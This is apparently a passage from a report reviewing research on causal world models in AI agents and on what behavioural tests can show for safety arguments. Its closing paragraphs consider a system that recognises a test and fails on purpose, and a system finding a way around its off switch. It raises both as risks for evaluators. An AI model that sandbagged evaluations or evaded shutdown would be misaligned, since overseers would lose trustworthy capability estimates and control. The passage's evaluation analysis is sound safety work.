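If a system lacks causal knowledge, its developer could try to supply it. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027), released in October 2026, studied agents whose work involves several connected parts, such as a shop's payment and shipping services. An agent may have seen many shipments follow payment updates and still wrongly predict what will happen if it changes a payment itself.

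The method, Causal Compose, records what happens elsewhere in the system after an action in one part, and keeps the links that turn up repeatedly. When the language model proposes an action, the method checks the action's prerequisites, predicts its effects and may send it back for revision. Afterwards it compares the prediction with the result. The chance of missing a true link provably shrinks quickly with more trials. If each trial has a 20% chance of revealing a link, 20 trials will miss it about 1% of the time. The proof doesn't limit the number of false links.

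The experiments used household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld) and customer service tasks for a shop and an airline (τ-bench). The main baseline predicts what comes next from recorded sequences, without causal structure. Other baselines had no world model, used correlations, or were given the true causal graph.

| Tasks completed | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
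| Recorded sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Correlations | 35.1% | 43.9% | 21.9% |
| True causal graph | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Causal Compose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

The method also raised the score in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, from 14.8 to 17.7, with 42% fewer calls to the model.

These results are weak evidence for the size of the benefit. Song and Cai do not name the language model, give no confidence intervals in their tables, and describe such comparisons as diagnostic. With 134 household tasks, each household score has a standard error of about 4 points. The lead of 12 points over recorded sequences is about twice the standard error of the difference, if the runs were independent. Several of the shop and airline scores are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests that some conditions had only 21 tasks, in which case the standard error would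 be about 11 points.

The agents with the true causal graph did not do best. In another comparison on τ-bench, they completed 45% of the tasks, and 75% when the researchers kept the same graph but highlighted the current goal in the prompt. If this difference is real, a system can be given the right causal information and fail to use it, so a developer cannot guarantee a minimum standard of behaviour just by giving the system a correct causal model.

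Song and Cai also varied the strength of a hidden confounder in a simulation with known equations. As the confounder's strength rose from zero to its highest value, the mean squared error of the model without causal structure rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the causal model's error stayed at 0.04. The causal model's advantage was about half as large when the observed action was a good indicator of the confounder. This agrees with the earlier examples, in which a record of the confounder or a close substitute made correlations safer to use.

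### What behaviour in one setting reveals about another

A developer may be unable to test a system under the conditions of use and have only records of its behaviour elsewhere. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can conclude from such records in the best case. They assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that it is right about the effects of each of its decisions in the setting where the observer watched it. They also assume that it always makes the best decision according to its own causal model, and that the observer knows its goal.

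Many causal models may fit the same records. The system is weakly predictable in a new setting if at least one decision would be worse than some alternative under all of these models, because the observer can then rule that decision out. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability is enough for a safety argument if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

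In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the records, 60% of patients recover with A and 40% with B, so the system prefers A. It is then to treat people who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that 40% of the earlier patients had naturally. Among those 40%, everyone recovered with A and half recovered with B. The observer doesn't know how the other 60% would have done at that level. Two causal models that fit all the records give opposite answers:

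| Recovery if everyone takes the second drug | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Range that the records allow | 40% to 100% | 20% to 80% |
| First causal model | 80% | 20% |
| Second causal model | 40% | 80% |

A system with the first model will choose A, and one with the second will choose B. The two systems would have behaved identically so far, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

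In this simple case, where the system decides without information about the individual patient, the observer can rule out B only if

P(level and recovery | do(A)) + P(level and no recovery | do(B)) > 1,

where "level" means that the patient naturally has the blood pressure that the drug produces. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If A still cured everyone at that level and B half of them, more than two-thirds of the earlier patients would have to have had that level for the observer to rule out B. Past behaviour is therefore most informative when the new conditions were already common.

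The bounds are looser under more realistic assumptions. With a fully grounded system, A could be up to 40 points worse than B or up to 80 points better. If the system's beliefs about the original setting may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, these limits widen to 55 and 88 points. If the system knows that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no record of its behaviour can rule out any decision. Knowing how common high blood pressure is in the new population can help, but not enough in this example. Observing the system in several settings, or knowing part of the causal structure, also narrows the range.

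The test is also harder to apply to dangerous decisions, because the observer has to know the results of every option in the original setting, including those the system avoids. If nobody has ever tried the dangerous option, the records contain no results to put into the formula.

The medical system may have an excellent causal model and choose correctly in the new conditions. But it could have behaved well in the old conditions without one, so a developer who wants to rely on the model needs either tests in the new conditions or evidence about the model itself.

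### Certifying the parts a task needs

A developer who plans a limited use for a system may not need to know much of what it believes. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying a system's knowledge one transition at a time. To know a transition is to know the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The earlier theorem about agents with many goals requires good performance on every goal up to a given length. Lu and colleagues prove that an imperfect agent that follows a fixed rule for each state and goal will fall short of any such standard on some sufficiently long goal. For example, an agent that does each step 99% as well as possible would do a chain of 500 steps less than 1% as well as possible.

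The procedure tests a single transition by offering the agent pairs of goals that depend only on that transition. Suppose an ordering agent presses "submit", and the tester wants to know what success rate it expects. The tester offers it a choice between getting exactly 89 or exactly 90 successes in 99 attempts, then a choice between exactly 90 and exactly 91. If the agent prefers 90 both times, and chooses as well as possible, it is acting as if each attempt succeeds between 90% and 91% of the time. The tester needs to see only the agent's first move for each pair, because that move shows which goal it has chosen.

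The procedure certifies the transition if the true probability P lies within the range implied by the agent's choices. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as possible on these goals, and n is the number of attempts, the error of the estimate is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With n = 100, P = 0.9 and δ = 1%, this is about 0.6 percentage points. The first term shrinks as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in the earlier theorem, so the test can reach the same accuracy with much shorter goals.

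The tester must already know P, or have a reliable estimate of it, so the procedure can't discover new facts. It can show whether the agent acts on an established fact, which is often what a safety argument needs. For example, the developer of a system that controls a chemical plant may know what a valve does and want evidence that the system's choices fit that knowledge.

In a simulated maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door where the agent's knowledge had passed certification, and the agent consistently found its way to both. When they placed a pen and paper where certification had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. They tested only agents in grid worlds and mazes. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, never chooses at random, and can get from any state to any other. Language models often violate the first two conditions, and the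 third fails when harm is irreversible.

Certifying that a system can do a task is also not enough to show that it is safe, because the transitions that lead to success are not always the ones that lead to harm. An ordering agent might pass every test on logging in, choosing an item and paying, and still not know that a second click on "submit" orders everything twice. Someone has to think of such hazards before the developer can add them to the list of transitions to certify. Rare hazards also require long tests. Even for a perfect agent, the error bound only falls below one in 10,000 when n is about 5,000.

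Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail certification, since the agent may have a wrong model or may have planned badly with a right one. They prove that when an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent, but we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent believes that model.

### What successes and failures can support

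An agent that discovers a randomly generated causal structure has shown that it can discover structures of that kind, unless it was lucky or the answer leaked. This supports a premise that the agent has at least this ability in such cases, but a safety argument usually needs the system to succeed reliably. On the same 54 *ACED* systems, GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs were accepted 43%, 22% and 31% of the time in three runs. To be 95% confident that a system overlooks a certain kind of harm less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent cases with no misses, and those cases must resemble the ones the system will encounter in use.

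Failures are harder to interpret, because a small change in the set-up can turn many of them into successes:

| Test | What the researchers changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ACED* repairs, GPT-6 Astra | Showed the agent its full history, not just its notes | 41% | 56% |
| *ACED* questions, GPT-6 Astra | Used one prompt with code instead of separate stages | 41% | 77% |
| *CausaLab*, GPT-5-mini | Added a check of the hypothesis against the data | 48% | 60% |
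| τ-bench, agent with the true causal graph | Highlighted the current goal | 45% | 75% |

A developer who had stopped at the first score in any of these rows would have underestimated what the system could do. The design of the agent can matter just as much. In *Schema* (2026), a language model writes a program that models an unfamiliar game, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. This agent solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a test of discovering hidden rules, whereas other agents have fallen short of people on tests of this kind. Putting an old model into a new design like this may raise its abilities without retraining.

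Statistics can't show that a system would fail in other set-ups because it failed in one. If it fails all of 54 independent tests, a developer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 5%, but only in the set-up tested. Even a 5% success rate may be too high for a ceiling premise, such as the premise that a system cannot find a way around its off switch. If the system has a 5% chance of finding one in each attempt, it will almost certainly find one within 100 attempts.

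For a failed test to be evidence of a ceiling on a system's causal knowledge, the system must also have done its best. It might fail because it misunderstood the instructions, ran out of turns or had no reason to try. It might also recognise the test and fail on purpose, which it could do without any causal knowledge of the structure being tested. Success on a hidden structure is very hard to fake. Evidence for a ceiling should therefore come from testers who tried hard to make the system succeed, with further training on the task, better tools, more attempts and rewards for success. If it still fails, the ceiling is more credible, although a system that deliberately held back throughout could still defeat the test.

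The argument for a ceiling can also rest on what information reaches the system. In the example with the two treatments, no system, however capable, could work out from the records alone which causal model is true. A developer who can show that the system's only data about some part of the world leave a question open in this way has a stronger argument than one who can only point to failed tests. But the argument no longer holds once the system can run its own experiment or read about someone else's.
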